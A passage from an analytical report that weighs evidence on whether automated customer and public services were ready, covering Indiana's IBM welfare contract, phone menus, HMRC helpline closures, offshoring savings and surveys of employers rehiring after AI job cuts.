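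IBM argued that the hybrid was a new system and that the company shouldn't have to pay for it. The state disagreed, and the Court of Appeals called the two systems "essentially the same", noting that IBM's proposal had always promised some in-person help and that the contract did not require a central call centre. When the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) upheld the award, Justice Slaughter dissented in part and identified this claim of sameness as a central premise of the ruling.

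The two systems could be similar enough for a contract claim and still need very different numbers of people. The trial court refused to charge IBM for the new employees' salaries because that would have paid the state to return to its earlier staffing levels. That return matters more for judging readiness than whether the software had a new name.

### The missing error rate

Nobody can say with confidence how much less accurate Indiana's decisions became. The contract's accuracy standards would apply only once the system was running in every county, which never happened. State officials could therefore approve each expansion without IBM having to meet those standards.

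The old system's error rate is also uncertain. Published figures include 4.38% and about 25%, which may measure different things, such as the share of money paid wrongly and the share of cases with any mistake. If the new system had made errors in 15% of cases, it would look more than three times as bad as the old one by the first figure and much better by the second. The state justified the project by citing "high error rates", so it should have chosen one definition of error and measured the rate in the pilot counties before the switch.

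The evidence on delays is stronger. The contract set timeliness standards that applied during the rollout, and IBM owed payments when it missed them. The trial judge, who ruled for IBM, still found that some of these measures "were consistently missing the mark".

### IBM's reply, and what the courts decided

IBM argued that events outside its control had overwhelmed a workable system. After the pilot began, the recession more than doubled Indiana's unemployment rate, applications rose sharply, and then floods hit the state. The state expanded IBM's duties 11 times, and a new health insurance programme attracted far more applicants than the state had forecast. IBM also said the state's real objection was to the loss of face-to-face contact, which had been the state's own idea.

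The case took seven years to go from the first trial verdict to a final ruling:

| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Trial court | No material breach by IBM; the state owes it about $52 million, later reduced to $49.5 million |
| 2014 | Court of Appeals | IBM committed a material breach |
| 2016 | Supreme Court | Same result, on different grounds; the trial court must set damages |
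| 2017 | Trial court, under a new judge | IBM owes $128 million, or about $78 million after subtracting what the state owes IBM |
| 2018 | Court of Appeals | Upholds the damages |
| 2019 | Supreme Court | Upholds the damages |

The first trial judge, David Dreyer, blamed both sides, describing "a perfect storm of misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, 2012). He also found too much evidence of political factors to hold that IBM had materially breached the contract.

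The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2016. It pointed out that IBM had neither asked to change the contract because of the recession nor given formal notice that the floods prevented it from doing the work, though it could have done either. IBM had received extra payment for the insurance applications. The court held that the state's motives for ending the contract were irrelevant and noted that IBM's own executives had admitted the project was performing poorly.

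The court decided that IBM could not use the recession and floods as a legal excuse, which leaves open how well the system would have worked in a normal year. The immediate problems in the pilot are the best evidence that it would have struggled anyway. But the recession must have made things worse, and the floods may have too, so any estimate of the system's quality from 2009 also reflects their effects.

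The contract was also written on the assumption that Indiana would have no significant economic downturn during its ten-year term. People apply for welfare when they lose their jobs, so a downturn was the event the system most needed to withstand. The parties had identified the risk and assigned it to IBM, but deciding who would pay did not add capacity to process applications. They could have asked how many staff they would need if applications rose by half, and where those staff would come from.

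Eric Holcomb, Indiana's governor at the time of the 2017 ruling, told Reuters (2017) that the ruling helped to vindicate the decision to end the contract. The ruling gave much less support to the state's decisions to sign the contract and to expand the system after the pilot.

### Was Texas a usable warning?

Indiana's planners borrowed Texas's idea of deciding eligibility remotely. Texas began a pilot in early 2006 with a group of contractors led by Accenture. The state postponed further expansion within months because of delays and processing problems, and ended the contract in March 2007.

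Indiana could have seen this signal before deployment. Texas had stopped expanding its project before Indiana signed with IBM, and it gave up on its contractor less than three months after the signing, before any Indiana county had switched. Indiana had also asked bidders to draw on their experience of similar projects in other states, so it had an obvious opportunity to ask what had gone wrong in Texas.

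Indiana could reply that it had a different contractor and a different plan. A state review committee had insisted on keeping at least one office in every county for in-person applications, and the contract called for a region-by-region rollout. Both were sensible precautions. A failure in one other state also does not show whether the design, the contractor or the local staffing was to blame, and abandoning every idea that has failed once would rule out many good ones.

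The Texas failure therefore gave Indiana strong reason to set strict conditions for expanding the project, but little reason to cancel it. Indiana could have required the 12 pilot counties to match the old system's speed and accuracy for several months before any other counties switched. The pilot went wrong immediately, which was evidence that the state's precautions had not been enough. Because this evidence came from Indiana's own offices and contractor, it was a better warning than the Texas failure, but the state still expanded the system.

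### What audits can prove about foresight

An audit can establish who knew what, and when. The rate of 150 files per advisor was known in July 2015. The pilot's cancellation, the failed tests and Gartner's report all came before the launch, when nobody knew how Phoenix would turn out. This evidence is much stronger than a chief executive's later account of what went wrong.

The Auditor General of Canada also tried to judge the launch fairly, calling it unreasonable "according to the information available at the time". That is the right standard, but it is hard to apply because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The auditors searched eight years of records knowing that the payroll system had failed. Any large software project produces many complaints in that time, and after a failure, a worried email looks prophetic even if nobody would have noticed it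 had the project succeeded.

Hindsight distorts measurements less than opinions. Knowing that Phoenix failed does not change the figure of 150 or the result of a failed test. But it may well affect how an auditor reads a warning from a nervous department, or whether the auditor concludes that executives "should have known" their cuts put the savings at risk.

Indiana's courts reached opposite conclusions from facts that the Court of Appeals called "largely undisputed" in 2014. They disagreed partly because the Supreme Court required a different test for a material breach, but the judges also gave different weight to the same praise from state officials. The Supreme Court discounted the praise because it came before 2009 and was mostly about the project as a whole. If the system had recovered in 2009, a history of the project might have quoted the nines and tens as early signs of success.

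We can't tell from either record how well a warning sign predicts failure, because auditors and courts mostly examine projects that went wrong. For example, if 30% of large payroll projects failed and 80% of those had cancelled a pilot, the chance of failure after a cancelled pilot would depend on how many successful projects had also cancelled one. It would be about 41% if half of them had, and about 77% if a tenth had, compared with 30% for all projects. The Phoenix audit describes one failed project that had cancelled its pilot, but it provides no data on how often successful projects did the same.

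The 2026 audit of Dayforce partly avoids these problems because the auditors wrote it before the launch. The same official, Jean Goulet, led both audits. This time the auditors reached a favourable overall verdict and recorded the risks, but they did not examine the software's development or testing. The first three organisations are due to switch in the 2027–28 financial year, and their pay records will show whether the auditors identified the right risks.

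## Phone menus, closed helplines and call centres brought back home

The records on Phoenix and Indiana each cover one project in detail. Evidence on older ways of cutting the cost of phone service is less detailed but covers far more organisations, including many that never reversed their changes. Companies made callers go through menus before reaching staff and moved calls abroad, and the UK tax authority tried to close some of its phone lines for much of the year. Customers complained especially about menus and closed lines, so these cases also help show when complaints are evidence that a system isn't ready.

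### How a menu routes a call

*Improving Customer Experience in Call Centers with Intelligent Customer-Agent Pairing*, a 2023 paper, describes a typical interactive voice response (IVR) system. The caller hears a welcome message and uses the keypad to choose from a fixed list. Each choice leads to a more specific list, and the final choice puts the caller in a department's queue. The caller has to guess how the company divides its work. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* notes that menus often use a company's internal terms, which makes guessing harder.

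Speech recognition lets callers describe the problem in their own words, and software then picks the department. *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a research review, summarises a 2002 field study by Suhm and colleagues in which callers found this easier to use than a touch-tone menu. But the software can misinterpret what callers say. In another study in the review, a train timetable line worked better when it detected likely recognition problems and switched to more cautious questions.

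A menu can work well on a large scale. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) uses data from a large US call centre where most callers finish in the automated system and another 50,000 to 65,000 each weekday ask for a person. Fewer than 3% of calls end with the caller giving up. Of the contacts that reach an employee, 97% involve only one employee, which suggests that callers usually get to the right department. These figures do not show how many callers who finished in the automated system had solved their problem.

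### Why containment became the target

Pay typically makes up 60% to 80% of a call centre's operating budget (Carmeli, 2014), so managers who need to save money look for calls that employees don't have to answer. ABC News' *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'* (2005) put the cost of a call at up to $1 a minute with an employee in the United States, about 40 cents with one in India and under 15 cents with a computer.

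At those prices, a menu can save money even if it fails most callers. A six-minute call costs $6 with a US employee and 90 cents with a computer. Suppose every caller spends six minutes in the menu, and those it doesn't help then spend six minutes with an employee. The company breaks even if 15% of callers finish in the menu. The other 85% each waste six minutes, which the company's accounts don't include.

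McKinsey describes a North American financial institution whose IVR handles more than ten million requests a year, about half of its calls, and saves about $100 million, or roughly $10 a request. Savings of this size probably help explain why McKinsey found that many organisations track only containment. When this institution redesigned its menus around what callers needed, containment rose by 2% to 5% and satisfaction by 10% to 25% on the calls it had changed. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, but the example is some evidence that a company can improve both measures at once.

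### Callers look for a way out

In 2005 Paul English, a Boston entrepreneur, published a list of shortcuts for getting past the phone menus of large American companies. English told NPR (2005) that the list had drawn over a million hits in a few months. Pressing zero did not always work, and CBS News reported that callers to Discover Card had to press the star key several times to reach a person. The list became a website, GetHuman, which also published standards for customer service and asked visitors to rate companies, according to United Press International's *Campaign to get human at customer service* (2006). By November 2006 the site covered 500 companies and government agencies.

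Journalists who tried the shortcuts got very different results. NPR staff tested 15 and reached a person in 56 seconds on average. For The Seattle Times' *How to outsmart automated phone systems* (2005), reporters using the shortcuts reached Southwest Airlines in 20 seconds but needed 16½ minutes to reach United Airlines. A shortcut gets a caller past the menu but not past the queue, so a shortage of staff may explain much of United's delay, and callers who blamed "the machine" for such waits may have been mistaken.

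English hoped that companies would see how much effort people put into avoiding their menus and would simplify them. Macy's, the department store chain, pledged in 2005 to make it easier to reach a person. The Seattle Times' *Navigating the automated-phone-system maze* (2006) reported that a year later, callers still faced a confusing array of options and had to give a Social Security number before the system would transfer them to the credit department.

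A million hits prove that many people were annoyed, but not what share of callers they were. Surveys give little help in estimating that share. *Automatically Frustrated* (Hammarberg) reported that about 83% of consumers thought IVR either brought no benefit or only saved the company money. *Consumers Dissatisfied With Interactive Voice Response* (Eddy, 2016) described a survey of 1,321 Americans, most of whom wanted a live agent from the start. Interactions, a company that sells alternatives to phone menus, co-ran the later survey, and its chief executive used the earlier one to argue that companies needed better systems.

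*What's wrong with IVR self‐service* (Dean, 2008) found that respondents strongly preferred a human operator and believed that companies had installed IVR to benefit themselves. But their satisfaction with it depended mainly on how quickly they could finish. A company that asks customers whether they like its menu will therefore hear complaints even if the menu works. It would learn more by measuring how long customers take to solve their problem.

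### A tax helpline that stayed open

On 19 March 2024, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, announced that it would close its helpline for Self Assessment, the system for filing one's own tax return, from April to September each year. Its helpline for VAT, a sales tax, would open only five days a month. Callers would have to use online services instead, including webchat and a chatbot that points people to official guidance.

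HMRC dropped the plan less than a day later. Its chief executive, Jim Harra, said the pace of change had to "match the public appetite for managing their tax affairs online", according to the BBC's *HMRC drops decision to close self-assessment helpline*. *Customer service* (2024), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives good reason to think that the online services could not yet replace the helpline, and that taxpayers were not phoning simply because they preferred to. When the auditors tried a sample of queries on the chatbot, about half would have needed an adviser. In a 2022 survey, 69% of people who had used both the phone and online services said they had phoned because they couldn't resolve the issue online.

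People were certainly willing to use the online services. They opened their online tax accounts and HMRC's app 199 million times in 2022–23, up from 62 million in 2016–17. The advisers' workload fell much more slowly than the number of calls they answered:

| | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 45.4 million | 38.3 million | 36.5 million |
| Calls deflected to other services | 11.0 million | 9.5 million | 12.3 million |
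| Calls answered by an adviser | 26.3 million | 20.5 million | 16.3 million |
| Average handling time | 11.4 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 15.1 minutes |
| Advisers' total handling time | 5.0 million hours | 4.7 million hours | 4.1 million hours |

Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, advisers answered 22% fewer calls, but each took 21% longer, so their total work fell by only 6%. Staffing theory predicts this pattern when simple questions move elsewhere, although the auditors note that advisers may also have become less efficient, or that callers who finally got through may have raised more issues. HMRC's estimate that 72% of calls were failure demand suggests another limit on what the website could save.

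The average wait for an adviser rose from five minutes in 2018–19 to nearly 23 minutes in 2023–24. Customers spent 7.0 million hours waiting in 2022–23, compared with the 4.7 million hours advisers spent handling their calls.

HMRC had first tested a closure in summer 2023, when it shut the Self Assessment helpline for three months with two working days' notice. The closure freed 350 staff for other work. HMRC concluded that more people had used its online services and that the closure had not reduced tax returns or payments, but it had not established whether people filed correct returns or found the help they needed. It compared survey scores from before and during the changes and found that satisfaction had fallen. Organisations that advise vulnerable taxpayers reported large increases in calls to their own helplines, so some of the demand had moved to charities. HMRC could have phoned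 a few hundred of the callers it had turned away and asked whether they had solved their problem.

HMRC could also raise its score on its main performance measure by closing lines. Its target was to answer 85% of attempts to reach an adviser, and it was answering about 67%. Suppose 100 people try to get through and 67 succeed. If HMRC closes a line that 20 of the 100 would have used, and the freed staff answer calls on other lines, it still answers 67 calls, but out of 80. Its score rises to 84% even though no more people get help. The auditors report that HMRC expected the closures to improve its published performance.

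Not every closure was a mistake. HMRC permanently closed its VAT registration helpline in May 2023, and by September the average time to process a registration had fallen from 40 working days to 20. Many people presumably called because registration was slow, so moving staff from answering those calls to processing applications may have removed the reason to call. A new registration system also cut processing times, so the closure doesn't explain all of the improvement.

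Online Child Benefit claims, introduced the same year, worked too. Staff who knew the benefit well led the project and designed for complicated cases first, because they expected a system that could handle those to handle the simple ones. HMRC had built other services by starting with the simplest cases. Payment times for the most straightforward claims fell from about 20 days to three, and 79% of claims came in online.

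In May 2024, hours after the audit came out, the Treasury announced another £51 million for the helplines (Williams, 2024, *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines*). The National Audit Office advised HMRC to plan staff cuts from digital services only after those services had improved and HMRC could estimate the benefits with confidence. HMRC had reason to know this already, because the auditors had reported in 2016 that it had been too optimistic about staff cuts and had to reverse some of them.

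### Dislike of machines, or bad service?

Customers may avoid a chatbot because they expect to start again with an employee, or because they dislike dealing with an algorithm. Dada and colleagues treat these as separate barriers. Warm transfers spare customers from starting again, but the dislike can persist however well the chatbot works. In a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, cited in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026), a chatbot sold as well as professional staff, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. The disclosure didn't change the chatbot's ability, so the fall in sales reflects how customers felt about machines.

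HMRC's surveys suggest that most taxpayers did not dislike online services as such. Satisfaction was 83% among people who had used a digital service, 63% among callers who reached an adviser, and 28% among callers who heard a message directing them elsewhere. The figures suggest that people were unhappy mainly because they were sent to a service that might not solve their problem. They do not show that online services were better than advisers, because the online services handled easier cases.

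A company can often use its call records to tell the two explanations apart. McKinsey notes that an IVR system can have hundreds of points where a caller may leave it for an employee. Callers who press zero before hearing any options probably dislike menus, or have learned that this one won't help. If many callers listen to three sets of options and press zero at the same point, the menu probably lacks the option they need.

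The reaction to HMRC's plan was informative because the critics had lived through the 2023 closures and could name tasks that taxpayers couldn't do online. It came before the 2024 closures had begun, so it could not be evidence of their results. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, warned in *HMRC halts decision to restrict helplines* (2024) that people who couldn't reach a person might give up and make more errors. Accountants use HMRC's phone lines, so they had an interest in keeping them open. LITRG (2024), which campaigns for taxpayers on low incomes, said HMRC needed to understand why people were phoning when online services existed. HMRC should have been able to answer that before it announced the closures.

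A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is ready, because unhappy customers who have a choice may leave without complaining. Dean found that frustration with IVR phone menus lowered people's opinion of the whole company, which would not show up in the menu's statistics.

### Laws that guarantee a person

Some governments require companies to give customers access to a person. The European Union's Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online. Customers using a company's online tools have the right to ask for a person before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026. The right covers only financial services, so it would not help someone who wants a refund from an airline.

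Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, goes further by prohibiting large companies and suppliers of basic services, such as energy and telecoms, from offering only automated service. It also requires them to answer 95% of calls asking for a person within three minutes on average. Spain enacted the law in December 2025 and gave companies until the end of December 2026 to adapt.

Without a time limit, a right to speak to a person does little for someone who has to wait half an hour. Meeting the limit should cost a well-staffed company almost nothing. The invented call centre with 68 staff and a load of 60 would answer more than 99% of its calls within three minutes. After cutting to 42 staff, with callers ringing back, it would miss the standard by a wide margin. A rule like Spain's therefore mainly affects companies that cut too many staff, and they can test their forecasts against the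 limit before making the cuts.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US bill that two senators introduced in July 2025, would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States. Companies would also have to notify the government before moving a call centre abroad. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

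### What happened to the savings from offshoring

The American bill treats AI and foreign call centres as similar threats to jobs. Offshoring (moving work to a company's own office abroad or to a foreign contractor) also resembles automation to a manager, who expects either one to lower the cost per call. Both also separate a task from the people who used to do the work around it. Researchers have studied offshoring across hundreds of projects, so it provides useful evidence on how well managers forecast such savings.

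Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013), in *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring*, analysed 531 projects at 183 American and European firms. Managers reported their expected and achieved savings as percentages of total costs. In 52% of projects the savings matched the forecast. In 27% they fell short by up to 10 percentage points, and in 21% by more than that. The average shortfall was 6.7 points across all projects, which works out at about 14 points for those that fell short.

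These figures make managers look somewhat worse than they were, because the researchers removed the few projects that had saved more than expected. Managers also reported their expectations from memory. Firms that fell short could still have saved money. A firm that expected to save 30% and missed by 6.7 points still saved about 23%. ABC News' prices show how a large saving can shrink without disappearing. Moving a call from the United States to India cuts its cost from $1 a minute to 40 cents, a saving of 60%. If calls then take 50% longer, the saving falls to 40%. If a fifth of callers also call back and talk to a US employee for as long as they would have originally, it falls to 20%.

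The shortfall averaged 7.9 points when firms used outside contractors and 5.3 points when they used their own foreign offices. Savings were at the same level in both groups, but firms had expected more from contractors. Shortfalls tended to be larger when the work depended heavily on the client's other processes, and smaller when the work was standardised. Among firms using contractors, complex tasks were associated with larger shortfalls, but this association was weaker at firms that were redesigning the whole process at the same time.

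In this study's raw data, call-centre projects fell short of their forecasts by about as much as other projects. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the work, such as standardisation, call centres appeared to miss by an extra 16 to 18 points. Call-centre work is unusually standardised, so the adjusted figure compares it with equally standardised work, of which there may be little. That figure does not mean that the typical call centre missed its forecast by that much.

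### Why firms bring the work back

*The reshoring of business services* (Albertoni, Elia and colleagues, 2017) used data from the same research network. Of 1,526 offshored services, firms planned to move 157, or about 10%, within three years, either home or to another foreign country. *Returning from Offshore*, also by Albertoni, Elia and colleagues, counted only moves home and found 113 out of 1,577, or 7%, apparently including some that were still plans. Call centres made up 19% of those 113 and 17% of the projects in Larsen and colleagues' sample, so they don't seem to have returned unusually often, though the samples differ.

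Larsen and colleagues mention the well-known case of Dell, the computer maker, which decided to take back work from its Indian service centres after unexpected problems with cultural and geographic distance.

The 2017 study tested that assumption on 454 services, 47 of which firms planned to move. Firms were more likely to plan a move if they were dissatisfied with access to new markets, and each extra point of dissatisfaction on a five-point scale multiplied the odds by about 1.6. Dissatisfaction with productivity and efficiency or with access to skilled staff did not predict a planned move. Firms were also more likely to plan a move if the service was easy to separate from their other work and, on weaker evidence, if they had originally gone abroad for cheap labour. Albertoni and colleagues conclude that firms sometimes move a service to pursue their original strategy in a better location,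 even when the first location performed well enough.

The finding that poor productivity didn't matter is uncertain, because the model uses 21 variables to explain only 47 planned moves, too few to rule out a moderate effect. But the study gives a reason not to read every reversal as a failure. A firm that moves its call centre from India to a cheaper country, or brings it home after wages rise, may have been right to offshore it at the time.

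### How far the comparison with AI holds

The forecasting errors probably carry over from outsourcing to automation. A manager can expect too much from a software vendor as easily as from a contractor, and can just as easily overlook the cost of coordinating a task with the rest of the business. The link between shortfalls and interdependent work also fits the economic models in which one badly done step spoils the others.

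The comparison is much weaker on what the new arrangement can do, because offshoring moves work from one group of people to another. An employee in Bangalore who gets a strange question can ask a colleague, and if many callers ask it, the company can add it to the training. A phone menu can't handle a question its designers left out. An AI agent falls in between, because it can respond to an unfamiliar request but may get it wrong. It can also repeat the same mistake with every caller, whereas a hundred employees will rarely all misunderstand a rule in the same way.

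Automation can also be harder to reverse than offshoring. When a company brings a call centre home, the people abroad still know how to do the work and can train their replacements. If the company automated the work and let its staff go, it may have nobody left who has done the job in the past two years.

The costs of offshoring and AI also tend to move in opposite directions. Chinese wages rose by more than 20% a year between 2008 and 2013, by one estimate that Albertoni and colleagues cite, which weakened the case for some offshoring. AI systems have been getting cheaper and more capable. A company that rejects an AI agent this year may therefore have good reason to try again next year, as McDonald's did with voice ordering, and a company that brings back staff may later cut them again. This makes the 7% and 10% figures from the offshoring studies poor estimates of how often companies will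 reverse AI job cuts.

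## Surveys of how often employers reverse AI job cuts

Several firms have surveyed employers and workers about how often companies reverse AI job cuts. To judge a new deployment, it helps to know the base rate, the share of comparable deployments that organisations later roll back, regardless of warning signs. The published figures range from 5% to 68%, largely because the surveys measure different things.

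The firms behind these surveys all sell something related to hiring or layoffs. Robert Half, which published its main result in *Navigating the AI era*, is a staffing agency. Orgvue (2025) sells workforce-planning software, and Careerminds helps laid-off workers find new jobs. SHL sells employment tests, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes its survey in detail. Visier, which counted rehires in personnel records for *Layoff Boomerangs*, sells software for analysing such records.

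| Sponsor | Who or what it covered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, US | More than 2,000 hiring managers, mid-2026 | Of managers who eliminated positions after adopting AI, those who added them back | 32% |
| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | The same | 34% |
| Orgvue | Business leaders, 2026 | Of organisations that cut jobs expecting AI savings, those that later rehired | 32% |
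| Careerminds | 600 HR leaders who had made layoffs in the past year, February 2026 | Of organisations with AI-led layoffs, those that refilled at least a quarter of the roles | 68% |
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK, June–July 2026 | Of all respondents, those who say AI replaced them and their employer then asked them back | 16% |
| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, 2018–2024 | Of people laid off for any reason, those the same employer rehired within 15 months | 5.3% |

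### What the 32% is a share of

Dawn Fay, Robert Half's operational president, told WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, that the company's 32% figure is a share of the managers who had eliminated positions, which matches the wording on the results page. News reports often attach the figure to the wrong group. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* gives it as 32% of all US hiring managers, and Robert Half's own *The AI hiring paradox* puts it at "3 in 10 employers". If a fifth of all managers had eliminated positions, 32% of that fifth would be 6.4% of all managers.

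Fortune made the opposite mistake with SHL's survey by reporting in its headline that employers were asking back nearly 20% of the US workers AI had replaced. The 19% is a share of all American respondents, as Hong (2026) explains in the article itself, *‘AI rebounding’*.

It is unclear whether AI caused all the job cuts in Robert Half's research. Its results page refers to positions eliminated "after implementing AI", which could include cuts made for other reasons. But Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes the same research as covering roles cut "primarily because of AI".

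A company that restores positions only because it has more customers may still have judged its AI system correctly. Among the US managers who brought roles back, 39% cited increased business demand, about as many as cited institutional knowledge (40%) or a greater need for human oversight (38%). Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that business demand tied with oversight as the most common reason. Managers could give several reasons, so some had both growing sales and disappointing software.

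### How a third of managers can restore very few jobs

Robert Half's result is consistent with very different shares of the eliminated jobs returning. For example, 100 managers might each eliminate ten positions, and 32 of them might later add some back. If each of the 32 restores one position, 3.2% of the 1,000 jobs return. If each restores five, 16% return, and if each restores all ten, 32% return.

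It also fits ordinary rehiring. If an employer rehires each laid-off person with probability r, independently of the others, a manager who lays off n people has this chance of rehiring at least one:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At Visier's rate of 5.3%, the chance of at least one rehire among seven layoffs is 32%. So if managers typically laid off about seven people each, normal rehiring could produce Robert Half's figure even if AI cuts were no more likely to fail than other cuts. The chance would be lower if rehires cluster in certain companies, as they probably do, and higher if it included positions refilled by new people, which Robert Half counts. Robert Half could test this by asking the same managers how often they restored positions they had cut for reasons unrelated to AI.

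Visier's data are useful because they record what employers did. But they cover 2018 to 2024, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, so most of the layoffs came before companies had AI agents. The rehiring rate also leaves out work that employers later gave to a new employee, a contractor or an office abroad, and cuts that they cancelled. In *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short*, Jacobs reports that the rate has risen recently and reads the rise as a sign that automation is disappointing employers. The data cannot establish that, because they do not separate AI layoffs from other layoffs. Andrea Derler of Visier was more careful in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), calling AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs".

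### Two results that are hard to believe

Careerminds is the only sponsor that asked how many of the cut roles employers refilled. It found that 32.7% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had refilled between a quarter and a half of them, and 35.6% had refilled more than half, according to HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. If the remaining organisations refilled less than a quarter, the average organisation restored between 26% and 60% of the roles it cut.

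That is hard to reconcile with Robert Half's finding that only 32% of managers restored any roles. HR leaders see the whole company, so they are more likely than a single manager to know of at least one rehire. But this doesn't explain why so many reported refilling a quarter of the roles or more. Careerminds also surveyed only people who had made layoffs in the past year, which left less time for rehiring and should have lowered its figure. The two firms probably reached different kinds of employers, or their respondents understood the questions differently.

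SHL's figure is implausibly high. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19% would be about 30 million people who lost a job to AI and were then invited back. Government figures quoted by Gallup put all US layoffs and discharges, for any reason, at 1.9 million in March 2026. At that rate, it would take about 16 months to reach 30 million. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted about 176,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January 2025 and October 2026. Its count leaves out unannounced cuts, but it would have to miss more than 99% of all AI job cuts for SHL's figure to be right, which is unlikely.

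SHL's respondents may have counted lost shifts or individual tasks as being replaced, or may have filled in the online form carelessly. Even accurate answers would not give a reversal rate, because that requires the number of people who were replaced by AI and never asked back. A survey of people who currently have jobs would miss many of them. As SmarterArticles notes, SHL also asked about invitations to return, so its figure includes people who were never rehired.

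### Regret is cheap to report

The most widely quoted figure on employers' regret comes from Orgvue's 2025 survey of 1,000 senior decision-makers at medium and large organisations. Of these, 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies.

A leader who made "wrong decisions" may have dismissed the wrong people or handled the process badly, but still think cutting jobs was right. Canadian HR Reporter reported the answer as 55% saying that "it was the wrong decision", which is a much stronger admission. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, credits a 55% regret figure to Forrester. Because the numbers match, Forrester may have been repeating Orgvue's result, so Forrester's figure should not count as a second finding without evidence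 of a separate survey.

Employers can admit regret in a survey more easily than they can rehire, which costs money and may embarrass the person who approved the cut. Orgvue's 2026 survey, as reported by HRTechEdge, found that 32% of organisations that cut jobs expecting AI savings had rehired. If 55% of such organisations still had regrets that year, at least two in five of those with regrets had not rehired anyone. According to Innovative Human Capital's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs*, 90% of the HR leaders in Careerminds' survey would handle their restructuring differently. That figure is even less informative, because it could cover anything from keeping the staff to communicating the cuts more kindly.

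Even the 39% figure for reported AI redundancies may be too high for businesses in general. An S&P Global survey found that the share of businesses that cut staff because of AI over 12 months was only 5 percentage points higher than the share that added staff. At that gap, 39% could have cut staff only if 34% had added some. The two surveys cover different companies and periods, so this is only a rough check.

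### Cuts that AI did not cause

AI-washing, or blaming AI for unrelated layoffs, appears to be common. A Resume.org survey, reported by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, found that about six in ten companies play up AI when explaining layoffs. Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, said wider economic conditions had influenced most recent workforce reductions. According to Information Age, companies gave AI as a reason for all of the nearly 4,500 Australian technology layoffs in the first three months of 2026, but it probably wasn't an important cause of them all.

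Some employers lay people off to replace them with AI before they have a system ready to do the work. Forrester, quoted in Briefly's *AI layoffs to backfire*, wrote that executives too often lay off workers "for the future promise of AI". In Orgvue's 2026 survey, 23% of the companies that made layoffs based them on general assumptions about AI, without specific analysis. Reversals of such cuts show that management decided too early, but they are weak evidence of how well a deployed system works.

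Mislabelled cuts can distort the reversal rate in either direction. Suppose 100 companies say they cut jobs because of AI, but 60 of them did so because they were short of money. If 40% of those 60 rehire when sales recover, and 20% of the other 40 rehire because the AI system disappoints, a survey will show a 32% reversal rate for AI cuts, when the true rate is 20%. If sales never recover and none of the 60 rehire, the survey will show 8%.

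Gartner (2026) gives another reason to doubt that job cuts reflect what the technology can do. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same whether the technology had produced high or poor returns.

### How many service teams have cut staff

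Customer service managers report far fewer cuts. In a survey of 321 service leaders that Gartner (2025) published in December, only 20% had reduced agent numbers because of AI. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs through the first quarter of 2027. Both figures come from the same survey, conducted in September and October 2025, and the larger one includes planned layoffs, so they don't show that layoffs rose between the two reports.

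Gartner did not ask these leaders whether they had reversed a cut, and only about 64 of them had a cut to reverse. Even with a random sample, a result of 32% from 64 people would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points.

The survey also found that 63% were reducing frontline staff gradually by not replacing people who left. If such a team later becomes too small, the manager advertises a vacancy and the hire looks like normal recruitment. Visier's method would miss this reversal because nobody was laid off. Service work may therefore have more undetected reversals than work where employers cut jobs through redundancies.

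### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Analysts' predictions often circulate alongside these survey results as if they were findings. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) described predictions by Forrester and Gartner under a subheading that said studies "find up to 50%" of companies rehiring or expressing regret. Four forecasts are in circulation, and they count different things:

- Half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire for similar work by 2027 (Gartner, February 2026).
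- Half of the organisations expecting major AI-driven cuts will abandon those plans by 2027 (Gartner, December 2025).
- Half of AI-attributed layoffs will be quietly reversed (Forrester, late 2025). Careerminds gives the deadline as 2027.
- By 2029, 30% of the employees laid off because AI replaced them "will need to be rehired" (Gartner (2026), in September).

The first forecast would already be wrong according to Robert Half's survey, where the figure is 32%, and right according to Careerminds', where it is 68%, because the threshold is half. "By 2027" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year. Forrester's forecast is hard to test because outsiders don't see quiet reversals. The 2029 forecast may never be testable, because an employer can need to rehire people and not do it.

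So far, there is relevant evidence only on Gartner's forecast about abandoned plans. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two of McKinsey's annual surveys. In the earlier survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in the later one, 14% said it had. If the same companies answered both times, at least 18 of every 32 expected reductions did not happen. This is consistent with Gartner's forecast, but McKinsey asked about reductions of any size, and some companies may have postponed their reductions rather than abandoned them.

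### The best available range

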